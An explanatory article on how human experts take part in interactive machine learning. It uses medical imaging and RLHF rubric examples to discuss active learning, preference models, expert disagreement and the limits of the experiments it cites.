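# Human experts in interactive machine learning: what they add and why the experiments are hard to replicate

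## Where a human expert can enter a machine-learning system

Interactive machine learning builds predictive software by having a person steer an algorithm while it is still learning. In the more common approach, automatic machine learning, people prepare the data and settings, start the algorithm and look at the results. Researchers have used the interactive approach to cut objects out of photographs and to group proteins into families, but much of the argument for it concerns medicine, where examples can be scarce and understanding them takes years of training.

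Andreas Holzinger, who works on medical informatics at the Medical University of Graz in Austria, argued in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics* (2016) that a doctor's judgement could help where algorithms have too few examples to learn from, as with rare diseases. He also warned that experiments on systems that include a human expert might be impossible to replicate.

### Learning to sort lung scans

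Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts chest CT scans (stacks of cross-sectional X-ray images) by whether they show a suspicious nodule, a small lump that might be cancer. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, marks each of 1,000 old scans "suspicious" or "not suspicious". Each mark is a label, and the marked scans are the training data. A feature is a measurable property that might help with the sorting, such as the nodule's diameter, its density or the spikiness of its edge. A scan's feature vector is its features written as a list of numbers.

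The training data are a set of pairs $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$, where $x_i$ is the feature vector of scan $i$ and $y_i$ is its label. The algorithm searches for a function $f$, called the model, that predicts $y$ from $x$. Early versions of $f$ predict badly. The algorithm repeatedly compares $f(x_i)$ with $y_i$ across the scans and adjusts the numbers inside $f$ to reduce the mismatch, a cycle called the training loop.

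If the model contradicts the label on 80 of the 1,000 scans, its training error is 8%. That figure makes the model look more accurate than it is, because the model was fitted to those scans, so developers also measure error on scans they held back. Two models with the same error rate can still make different mistakes, with one sending healthy people for needless tests and the other missing cancers. Someone has to decide how much worse a missed cancer is, and that decision goes into the cost function, the formula the algorithm minimises. Modern neural networks derive their own features from the pixels, so nobody has to list features such as diameter for them, but a network that learns to classify scans from labels still needs the radiologist to supply those labels.

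### Holzinger's four arrangements

Holzinger distinguishes four arrangements by what the person does and when.

In unsupervised learning, the algorithm receives the scans without labels and groups similar ones together. One group might hold mostly scans of spiky nodules, and another mostly scans from one brand of scanner. The person tunes settings, such as the number of groups, and inspects the result. Holzinger counts even this as a kind of human interaction, so all of his arrangements involve people.

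The hospital example uses supervised learning. The radiologist labels the scans, picks the features, or does both before training starts, then checks the finished model. In semi-supervised learning, the radiologist has the same role but labels fewer scans, perhaps 100, and the algorithm extends those labels to the unlabeled scans that look most similar.

In the interactive arrangement, the expert takes part in the training phase, influencing step by step quantities such as the cost function or the distance measure, which defines how similar two scans are. Holzinger gives an example from clustering, the grouping of similar items. The algorithm proposes a grouping, the user asks it to split one group or merge two others, and the algorithm adjusts the grouping locally. They repeat this until the user is satisfied. A radiologist could use it to split a group that mixes old scars with tumours.

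Holzinger defines interactive machine learning as algorithms that interact with agents, human or computational, and "can optimize their learning behavior through these interactions". Labelling a dataset in advance does not meet this definition, whatever the labeller's expertise. If a radiologist marks 1,000 scans in March and an algorithm trains on them in April, no label depends on what the algorithm has learned. A practical test is whether the expert's answer on one scan can change which scans they see later. It can in active learning, where the algorithm selects the scans it is least certain about and requests labels for those. Holzinger accordingly names active learning as one of the roots of the interactive approach, although the radiologist only labels scans in both cases.

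*Interactive Training* (2025) reserves "interactive machine learning" for feedback that goes beyond labels, such as corrected predictions, and uses "machine teaching" where a domain expert explicitly controls the training. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) recommends looking at who makes each choice within a system instead of giving the whole application one name. That seems better, since a single tool may let the algorithm pick the scan and the radiologist pick the kind of correction.

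### The training loop and the decision loop

An expert who takes part in training changes the model itself. In *Lung Infection Quantification of COVID-19 in CT Images with Deep Learning*, Shan, Gao and colleagues (2020) used radiologists in this way to train a neural network that outlines infected lung tissue. The radiologists outlined a first batch of 36 scans by hand, and the team trained a model on them. The model then outlined the next batch, the radiologists corrected its outlines, and the team retrained it on the enlarged set, which grew to 114 scans and then to 249.

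Outlining one scan by hand took 211 minutes on average. It took 31 minutes with help from the first model, 12 with the second, and 5 with the third. The researchers also tested each model on 300 other patients, using the Dice score, which measures overlap with the radiologists' outlines from 0 to 100%. The score was 85.1% for the first model, 91.0% for the second, and 91.6% for the third.

At those averages, outlining all 249 scans by hand would have taken close to 880 hours, while the loop took about 195. The accuracy is harder to attribute to the interaction, because each successive model also had more scans to learn from, and Shan and colleagues report no comparison model trained on 249 scans outlined entirely by hand.

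In the decision loop, a finished model's output becomes an action. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* examined 650 consecutive scans from Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group that uses a nodule detector cleared by the Food and Drug Administration. The detector listed the number, position and size of the nodules, and one of 18 chest radiologists then wrote the report with that list available. Rejecting a finding changed that patient's report but did not change the model.

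Hospitals can place the radiologist at different points in this loop. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* describes simulations in which software filtered the scans before any radiologist saw them, assisted on every scan, or flagged possible misses afterwards. Only filtering lowered both the share of people called back (from 22.1% to 20.8%) and the mean reading time (from 164 to 143 seconds). It did so because radiologists no longer read the scans the software had marked negative.

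People can interact extensively with a model without training it. In *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation*, Dong, Chi and colleagues (2026) had people outline lung nodules by clicking on a scan. A left click marked tissue to include, a right click marked tissue to leave out, and a general-purpose image model redrew the outline after each click. The clicks changed only that outline, not the model. The people did learn, however. A senior radiologist who outlined the same scan seven times needed 14 clicks on the first attempt and three on the last.

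*Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task* (2026) describes a model that makes a diagnosis and also predicts a secondary finding. When the radiologist corrects the secondary finding, the system adjusts its internal encoding of that one image to fit the correction and then recomputes the diagnosis, without retraining. According to the paper, training on users' feedback is "not allowed for products in clinical use". That claim is sweeping, but if it is even roughly right, doctors who use approved products will mostly be in the decision loop, whatever the interface looks like.

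The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify whether a person takes part in training a model or in inference, the running of a finished model. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase makes deployed systems seem unjustifiably safe. They accept the word "loop" for interactive machine learning, where feedback does return to the model, but note that "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". They advise asking which kind of participation is meant.

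Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, ask who has the final say. In one example, a physician prescribes steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, and software suggests reconsidering. The researchers call this AI-in-the-loop because the physician can overrule the software and would be treating the patient with or without it. They argue that a study of such a system should measure its effects on the physician's decisions and the patient's health, since the model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to either.

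### Who counts as an expert

An expert here is someone whose training in the subject lets them judge items that an untrained person would often get wrong. They don't need to know anything about machine learning. A user of a film-recommendation service also corrects a learning system, but the corrections concern the user's own taste, which nobody else knows better, whereas a biopsy may prove a radiologist wrong. Crowd workers judge the same sort of item as the expert after brief instruction, and projects recruit many of them so that individual mistakes cancel out. Holzinger also sees a role for crowds, citing Foldit, an online game whose players search for protein structures.

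Dong and colleagues offer some evidence on how much expertise matters. Their five participants were a radiologist with 12 years' experience, a medical student and three people with no medical background, who received a 90-minute lesson. With the clicking tool, the lay annotators' outlines improved by 3.8% over those they drew by hand and roughly matched the student's hand-drawn ones. The radiologist's outlines improved by 1.4%, but the radiologist worked slightly more slowly with the tool than by hand.

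Lay annotators still did worse than the radiologist and the student on ground-glass nodules, which are faint, hazy patches only slightly denser than the healthy lung around them. Lay annotators failed most often on these nodules, while the radiologist and the student used the surrounding anatomy to find the edges. One radiologist and one student are a very small sample, and radiologists also drew the reference outlines, so the scores partly measure agreement with radiologists. Still, the result suggests that expertise matters most when the visible edge isn't enough to determine the outline.

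### From Ware to Holzinger

The term is older than Holzinger's paper. In *Interactive machine learning*, Ware and colleagues (2001) let people build a classifier, a model that assigns items to categories, through a simple visual display and without help from a learning algorithm. Even users with no knowledge of the subject often built good classifiers when a few attributes were enough to predict the category. Standard algorithms did better when many attributes interacted. In one further example an "expert user" far outdid the algorithms, but the example was artificial.

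*Interactive machine learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes Crayons, a program in which the user and the learning algorithm take turns. The user paints a few strokes to mark, say, a hand and its background. The program classifies every pixel, the user paints over the mistakes, and the program classifies the pixels again.

In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) surveyed the work that followed and distinguished it by its model updates, which are immediate, small and limited to one aspect of the model. They contrast this with a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures, met biochemists to hear which proteins did not belong together, and recomputed everything before the next meeting. By that standard, Shan and colleagues ran a slow version of the interactive approach, since they retrained in a few large batches.

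Amershi and colleagues also noted that user and system influence each other so closely that experimenters cannot study the system in isolation. For example, a cellist training a program to recognise her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

Holzinger cited none of these three works. He described the term "interactive machine learning" as "not yet well used" and traced the idea to active learning, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and preference learning (learning from comparisons). He applied it to medicine.

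### The claims to be tested

Holzinger argues that people sometimes still outperform algorithms, citing the "instinctive, often almost instantaneous interpretation of complex patterns" in diagnostic radiology. A single task would make this claim true, so a useful test has to identify which tasks people do better and whether their advantage has lasted since 2016. He also calls expert guidance a promising technique for radiology image search, in which the system retrieves images from an archive and the physician judges which are relevant. He supports both claims with earlier literature and reports no experiment of his own.

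Holzinger's third claim is that experiments with interactive systems are "very difficult or even impossible to replicate", because people are subjective and individual and cannot be copied like data or code. "Replicate" can mean two things. A rerun repeats a study with the same materials, code and inputs to get the same output. For example, putting the same 1,000 scans through the same program should produce the same model. A replication tests the same claim again with new participants or new data, for instance with other radiologists at another hospital. Holzinger does not distinguish between the two. His reason applies directly to reruns, but whether it also rules out replications is a separate question.

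Holzinger acknowledged that there was "little quantitative evidence" that interactive algorithms are effective or efficient, and practically none on how the interaction improves them. He suggested that automatic machine learning might dominate because researchers can evaluate it more easily and so publish faster. That may be true, but automatic methods could also dominate because they work better, and the difficulty of running an experiment is not evidence about what it would have found. He still considered the ultimate goal to be algorithms that learn without a human in the loop, though he thought this goal "elusive in the near future" in medicine.

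## How an expert's answers change what the algorithm learns

During training, an expert can label a case, say which of two outputs is better, reorganise groups the algorithm has formed, or write down what a good output must contain. Each kind of answer changes a different part of the system and is prone to different errors.

### Labels on chosen scans

Uncertainty sampling, the form of active learning that asks about the least certain scan, needs a measure of uncertainty. One such measure is predictive entropy:

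$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c(x)\,\log_2 p_c(x)$$

Here $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to label $c$ for scan $x$. A scan with a 50% chance of being suspicious has an entropy of 1, and one with a 90% chance has an entropy of 0.47, so the algorithm sends the radiologist the 50% scan. It then retrains the model on the new label, recalculates the entropies and picks the next scan.

Suppose that nodules are suspicious only if their diameter is above some cut-off, and sort 1,000 scans by diameter from smallest to largest. The cut-off can fall in 1,001 places, and if all of them are equally likely, the model is least certain about the scan in the middle. If the radiologist labels scan 500 "not suspicious", scans 1 to 499 must be "not suspicious" too, so the next query is scan 750. Each answer halves the remaining range. Ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so about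 10 labels are enough to classify all 1,000 scans. MIT CSAIL's course page *Growing or Compressing Datasets* shows that, for problems like this, the error after $n$ labels shrinks like $2^{-n}$ with chosen cases and like $1/n$ with random ones.

Suppose the true cut-off lies between scans 700 and 701, but the radiologist wrongly calls scan 500 suspicious on the first query. The algorithm then rules out every cut-off above scan 500. The radiologist correctly answers "not suspicious" to the remaining queries, and the search ends just below scan 500. The model now gets 201 scans wrong, from 500 to 700. If the radiologist had labelled all 1,000 scans and made the same mistake, the best-fitting cut-off would still be just above scan 700, because moving it to fit the mistaken label would contradict 200 correct ones.

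A radiologist who errs on 5% of queries has a 40% chance of making at least one error in ten. Taking the majority answer of three radiologists on each scan cuts that to about 7% and needs only 30 labels, but this assumes their errors are independent. The risk is also a bit less serious than it looks, because early queries, where an error does the most damage, usually concern scans far from the cut-off, which are easier to judge.

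The advantage shrinks on real scans, which don't line up along one measurement. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) trained more than 7,500 networks to outline structures in 3D scans of the heart, the kidneys, the abdominal organs and the hippocampus (a part of the brain). The algorithm picked small blocks of a scan for labelling. Five uncertainty-based methods all beat random picking, but that is a weak baseline because many random blocks contain only background. None of the five reliably beat the researchers' stronger baseline, which aimed about two thirds of its blocks at a randomly chosen structure or its edge.

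Predictive entropy did best of the five overall, but it tended to pick near-duplicates when only a few labels were available. On the abdominal scans, which contain 15 organs, all the uncertainty-based methods had trouble with small organs such as the adrenal glands, and some of the resulting models missed one of these organs completely.

In the follow-up paper *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2026) changed the entropy rule in two ways. They spread two thirds of the queries evenly across the structures, and they added random noise to the ranking, strong at first and weaker later, so that early picks would differ from one another. The new rule did better on average than the improved random baselines but lost to the stronger one in about a fifth of comparisons, nearly all on abdominal scans with few labels. They then ran the new rule on four new datasets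 without adjusting it to any of them. The table gives the final Dice scores.

| Structures to outline | Random blocks | Random, aimed at structures | Plain entropy | Modified entropy | Training on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver and liver tumours | 52.4 | 50.1 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 77.3 |
| 16 organs | 78.0 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 80.7 |
| 42 dental structures | 64.3 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 72.6 |
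| Breast lesions | 58.2 | 45.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 71.0 |

Choosing the blocks with the modified rule gained 13 points over random picking for the liver, but less than half a point for the 16 organs. A hospital would struggle to predict which result it would get, and it can't easily check afterwards, because a fair comparison means paying for the labels twice. Lüth and colleagues call this the "validation paradox". These experiments used labels already stored in the datasets, so nobody had to label the blocks.

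There is less evidence on whether the labeller needs to be an expert than on which cases to label. thenote.app's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* summarises a 2025 Google project on detecting unsafe advertisements. Google replaced 100,000 crowdsourced labels with fewer than 500 expert labels on borderline cases, and the model's agreement with experts improved. Because Google changed both who labelled and what they labelled, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from expertise.

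*Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, 2023) compared labels from crowd workers with labels from concept owners, people who wanted an image classifier for a concept of their own. The owners' labels were more useful than the crowd workers' when the concept was subtle or difficult. This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' study, in which lay annotators struggled most with ground-glass nodules. But the owners had defined the concepts themselves, an advantage that a radiologist looking for cancer doesn't have.

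### Comparisons

A doctor may find it hard to score a treatment plan out of 10 but easy to say which of two plans is better. Holzinger saw this as a reason to use preference learning in medicine, where a numerical reward is often missing. He cited a simulation of cancer treatment in which the algorithm learned from comparisons between actions.

To learn from such answers, the algorithm needs to turn "A is better than B" into numbers. The model that Holzinger describes assumes that each item has a hidden value $f$, and that a person perceives this value plus some random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two errors has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and so

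$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers A, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Equal values give 50%. A gap of one $\sigma$ gives 76%.

Developers of language models usually use a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the bell curve with a simpler function of the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$:

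$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers more probable. Suppose two draft replies to a patient both start with a score of 0, so $P$ is 50%, and a physician prefers A. The algorithm raises $s_A$ and lowers $s_B$ in proportion to $1-P$. With a step size of 1, each score moves by 0.5 and $P$ rises to 73%. If the physician gives the same answer again, each score moves by only 0.27, because the model already gave that answer a probability of 73%, and $P$ rises to 82%.

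*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how the same idea trains a language model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several outputs, and the developers combine the rankings where more than one person judged the same output. The developers then train a reward model, a separate network that predicts any output's score, and adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher predicted scores. The reward model lets a limited number of human answers influence millions of outputs that no person has read. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons.

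A comparison doesn't record whether both replies were dangerous, and it may not record a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites decades of survey research in which people readily answered questions they had no opinion on, and argues that annotators do the same. The formula also treats all disagreement as random error around one shared value. If half of a panel firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B, the two replies get equal scores, just as they would if the whole panel were indifferent.

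Developers can also have an AI do most of the comparing. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method in which an AI labels every comparison and people relabel a selected 6–7% of them. Models trained this way beat models trained on AI labels alone. They also beat models for which people labeled the same number of randomly chosen comparisons, so the choice of cases mattered here as well.

They even beat models trained entirely on human labels, which is odd because the human corrections came from that same set of labels. The human labels may contain many mistakes, or the judge, itself a language model, may share some of the AI labeller's preferences. The study used general datasets of chat replies and summaries, so its results are better evidence about human labels than about expertise.

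### Splitting and merging groups

Holzinger's example of a user who splits and merges groups comes from *Local algorithms for interactive clustering* (Awasthi, Balcan and Voevodski, 2013). The user names the groups to split or merge but doesn't say where each item should go, because that would mean inspecting every item. The algorithm may move only the items in the named groups.

Before the user sees anything, the algorithm builds a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar groups of items until one group contains them all. To split a group, it finds where the group's items first separate in the tree. Merging two groups is harder because either may contain items that don't belong. One version of the algorithm finds the smallest branch that contains enough items from both groups and joins only those items.

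Awasthi and colleagues proved a limit on how many requests this takes. Suppose there are $n$ items and the user has $k$ groups in mind. Let $\delta_o$ count the extra target groups mixed into the current groups, and $\delta_u$ the extra pieces into which the current grouping breaks the target groups. If at least a share $\eta$ of each group in a merge request belongs to the same target group, and $\eta$ is more than half, the user needs at most

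$$\delta_o \text{ splits} \quad\text{and}\quad 2(\delta_u + k)\,\log_{1/(1-\eta)} n \text{ merges.}$$

With 1,000 scans, 10 target groups, 5 extra pieces and $\eta = 0.75$, the limit is about 150 merges. That is less work than sorting 1,000 scans by hand, but it is still a lot for a radiologist.

The proof assumes that the similarity measure fits the user's idea of the groups, meaning that any part of a target group is more similar, on average, to the rest of that group than to any part of another group. The method fails when an expert knows a subtle distinction that the measure misses. If old scars and tumours look alike on the measurements that the algorithm uses, the tree won't contain the split that separates them, however often the radiologist asks for one. The radiologist would have to change the similarity measure itself, which is the deeper kind of influence that Holzinger had in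 mind.

Holzinger wrote that the work offered "strong experimental evidence" of practical use. That seems fair for single splits. On 20 groups of Google business listings that wrongly mixed several businesses, the new method made 19 clean splits, against 13 for the best of three standard techniques. The evidence for the full loop is weaker, because no people took part. Instead, a program that had the correct grouping made valid requests at random on sets of about 300 newsgroup posts. When the starting groups were already about 95% correct and the researchers had removed the most unusual posts, the program often reached the target in fewer than 100 requests. When the starting groups were poor and the unusual posts were left in, it sometimes never reached the target. A person might do better than the program by choosing the worst groups first, or do worse by changing their mind halfway.

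### Written criteria

Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain. A rubric is a list of such criteria with points attached, and a grader, usually another language model, checks each criterion against an answer. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give the usual score:

$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,v_k(y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $v_k(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a patient writes about chest pain. A physician gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −6 for naming a diagnosis with false confidence. An answer that advises emergency care but states with false confidence that the patient is having a heart attack scores (10 − 6)/15, or 0.27.

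The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to produce 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, TechRound reports, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading.

A successor, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026 and covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. According to the paper's abstract, at least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses.

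OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but a rubric score can also serve as a reward. The language model writes several answers, the grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes this kind of training, starting from HealthBench's physician-written criteria and points.

*Autorubric* (2026) gives an idea of scale, though its task was following complicated instructions, not medicine. The researchers had 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-checked criteria, and trained a small model on four fifths of them. The model's average score on the remaining prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the automatic grading cost about $12. The researchers also used the remaining prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

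Writing criteria is interactive when physicians revise them after seeing what the model now produces. Criteria written once, before training, are no more interactive than scans labelled in advance. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes something close to the interactive kind, in which physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses and their feedback becomes rubrics. OpenAI presents the rubrics mainly as a way to measure responses, but says the feedback also informs how ChatGPT answers health questions.

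A rubric fails when its list of criteria leaves something out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a mathematical result that any fixed, finite list of criteria entirely misses some notion of quality. Training on the list doesn't reward a model for preserving what the list omits.

The grader can also misapply a good criterion, and this happens more often on specialist material. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compared AI graders with people on 500 expert and 500 general prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the graders averaged 0.768 on the expert prompts and 0.811 on the general ones.

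Experts also write bad criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded the chemistry part of one benchmark from their study because its expert-written rubrics were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that the physician-written answers supplied with HealthBench score poorly on its rubrics. Perhaps doctors list more in a rubric than they would write to a patient.

### Replacing the expert with AI feedback

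A language model can write a rubric in seconds, which gives developers a reason to leave the physicians out. Several research groups have tested what developers lose by doing so.

Generated rubrics often look plausible but measure something different from the experts' rubrics. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) describes a school science task where teachers' rubrics counted how many scientific questions a pupil asked and how varied they were. The generated rubrics instead rewarded depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. Someone who had never seen the teachers' rubrics might well prefer the generated ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found something similar on HealthBench, where models captured the general intent of the physicians' rubrics but missed the fine clinical detail.

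*Rubricon* measures how closely generated rubrics match expert ones. Tkachenko and colleagues had eight language models answer each task, ranked the answers by each rubric, and scored the agreement between the two rankings from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Their method beat every rival with an average of 0.43, scoring 0.39 on HealthBench and 0.52 on finance and law tasks. On those benchmarks, the rubric generator also had help from experts. It saw a physician's sample answer for each HealthBench task and an expert's reasoning for each finance or law task.

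A rubric that agrees this loosely with the experts can still train a model. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model with AI-generated rubrics on 1,204 health prompts, then scored it on 500 others using the physicians' criteria. Its score rose by 20.5%. They didn't train a model on the physicians' own rubrics for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show what the physicians would have added.

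*ClinAlign* (2026) compares training on AI-drafted rubrics with training on the same drafts after physicians edited them. The drafts alone produced strong gains, and the edited versions did better, most clearly on HealthBench and on a general test of open-ended questions. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so an advantage there might only mean that physicians agree with each other. The gain on the general test makes that explanation less likely.

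*ClinAlign* also drew general principles from the edited rubrics and used them to generate criteria for 16,872 further medical queries. Even without those queries, training on rubrics generated from the principles worked nearly as well as training on the physician-edited ones. If that holds elsewhere, a modest amount of editing could provide useful criteria for many more queries.

The AI feedback that experts are compared with keeps changing. *RubricHub* (2026) reports that replacing one set of machine-written rubrics with a better one raised a model's HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. A study that finds physicians far ahead of AI feedback may therefore just have used a poor rubric generator. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that generated rubrics match human preferences better when the generator sees a reference answer, which in that study stood in for expert supervision. This finding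 is likely to last longer than a measured gap between physicians and AI feedback. Tkachenko and colleagues, who have an incentive to promote automation, still recommend that experts always review the result.

### Time, fatigue and disagreement

Expert answers are slow to collect. At two minutes each, OpenAI's 700,000 physician reviews would have taken more than 23,000 hours. The number of answers also understates the work, because algorithms often select the queries that are most laborious to answer. In the *nnActive* experiments, predictive entropy tended to select blocks full of structures to outline, which take far longer to label than empty background. Smaller batches of queries produced better models but required more rounds of retraining, and a radiologist in a real project would have to wait during each round or come back later.

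Fatigue is harder to measure. Radiologists normally see many easy scans between the difficult ones. Uncertainty sampling removes the easy ones, so people would probably tire faster and make more mistakes. An experiment that reads its answers from a stored dataset can't detect this, because the accuracy of a stored label doesn't depend on how many labels the algorithm has already requested.

Disagreement between experts is much better documented. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Most answers had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Only 2.4% of the variation came from some physicians being generally stricter than others. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case and how each physician read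 it. Replacing the harshest graders would therefore barely reduce disagreement, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good answers and split over borderline ones. Part of this pattern arises because Borgohain and Mariathas measured both quality and agreement from the same votes, but a smaller effect remained after they corrected for this. This is a problem for active learning if the cases the model is uncertain about also divide physicians, because uncertainty sampling would then ask an expert about the cases where a single expert's answer is least reliable.

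Some of this disagreement looks avoidable. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Telling them more about the patient might help, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, found far more persistent disagreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight factors. Their reliability, where 1 means full agreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On some factors, two psychiatrists' average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another put keeping the patient engaged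 first, and the third stressed the patient's culture.

The two studies seem to conflict over how much the individual expert matters, but they asked experts for different kinds of judgment. HealthBench's physicians marked whether an answer met one specific criterion, while the psychiatrists rated broad qualities and had to decide for themselves what counted. Narrow criteria probably leave less room for an expert's personal philosophy, but three psychiatrists are too few to tell whether the difference between the studies comes from the criteria, from psychiatry, or from these three people.

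Jafari and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, but a model trained only on the safety-first psychiatrist's ratings would probably learn to send people to emergency services sooner. Its users would have no way of knowing that another psychiatrist would have taught it otherwise. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings doesn't solve this, since the average represents an approach that none of them holds. The researchers recommend training methods that keep the disagreement visible.

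*RubricsTree* (2026) does the opposite and trains only on HealthBench's "consensus" criteria, which a panel of physicians had strongly agreed on, such as when to refer someone to emergency care. It describes these criteria as unambiguous. But Borgohain and Mariathas examined the same criteria and found that graders disagreed about whether the answer met them in 25.8% of emergency referral cases, even though physicians had agreed that the criteria matter.

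## Why an expert may know what an algorithm does not

Expert answers are slow to collect and often inconsistent, so asking for them only makes sense if experts know something that the algorithm can't learn more easily some other way. Experts might need fewer examples, recognise patterns they can't describe, have information that is missing from the data, or find good solutions without searching through all the bad ones. Holzinger cited most of these advantages in 2016, and some of those claims have held up better than others.

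### Learning from a few examples

Infinitely many curves fit any handful of points on a graph, so predicting the next point means assuming that some curves are more likely than others. Holzinger wrote that algorithms do badly on some problems of this kind that are "very easy to solve for humans". The experiment behind this remark is in *The Human Kernel* (Wilson, Dann and colleagues, 2015).

They compared people with Gaussian processes, models that predict the value at a new point from the values at known points and give more weight to points that are similar. A formula called the kernel defines "similar". A standard choice is the RBF kernel:

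$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If $\ell$ is 1, points one unit apart have a similarity of 0.61, and points three units apart have a similarity of 0.01. A few units beyond the last known point, the known points have little effect on the prediction, which returns to the model's starting guess. A model with this kernel therefore can't continue a zigzag for long, even if the pattern looks obvious to a person.

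Wilson and colleagues showed 40 people part of a sawtooth curve and part of a step-shaped curve and asked them to continue each one. Some people continued the sawtooth sensibly, while a Gaussian process with a kernel more flexible than the RBF kernel soon returned to its starting guess. On the steps, the more flexible kernel captured some of the structure but was overconfident, and the RBF kernel captured very little.

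People's answers were less impressive than "very easy" suggests. The researchers sorted the sawtooth answers into three groups and described only one group's continuations as reasonable. For the steps, the answers that looked reasonable came from people who took between 50 and 200 seconds and whose curves didn't swing too widely. The researchers judged the curves by eye and didn't score errors. They recruited everyone through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for casual online work, so the experiment tested people in general rather than experts.

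People's assumptions could also mislead them. In another task, participants saw five points from a hidden curve and ranked seven candidate curves. The curve that a standard statistical criterion favoured received 37% of first-place votes, while the true curve received less than half as many. Participants tended to prefer curves that were too simple over ones that were too complicated, which helps only when the true curve is simple.

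The researchers then inferred the kernels that would have produced people's answers. A Gaussian process using these kernels continued the curves much as people had. This weakens the case for keeping a person in the training loop, because once someone has extracted a person's starting assumptions, the algorithm can reuse them without that person. *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems* (2017), which cites the same experiment, points to something harder to extract, which is the reason two items are similar. A kernel measures how similar they are but doesn't explain why, and a person who understands the subject may know.

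The comparison with standard kernels is now mostly of historical interest. Large neural networks acquire their starting assumptions from enormous amounts of other data, and can then learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without retraining. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well systems learn unfamiliar tasks. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

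*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24.03%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. Commercial models, which can use far more computing power than the competition allows, score higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also learned from less experience than people did, needing fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. The human sample was about 500 members of the public.

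That result depended on software that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. When the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote, its best score was 62.7%. Faisal reports that by December the highest score with this restriction was 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2.

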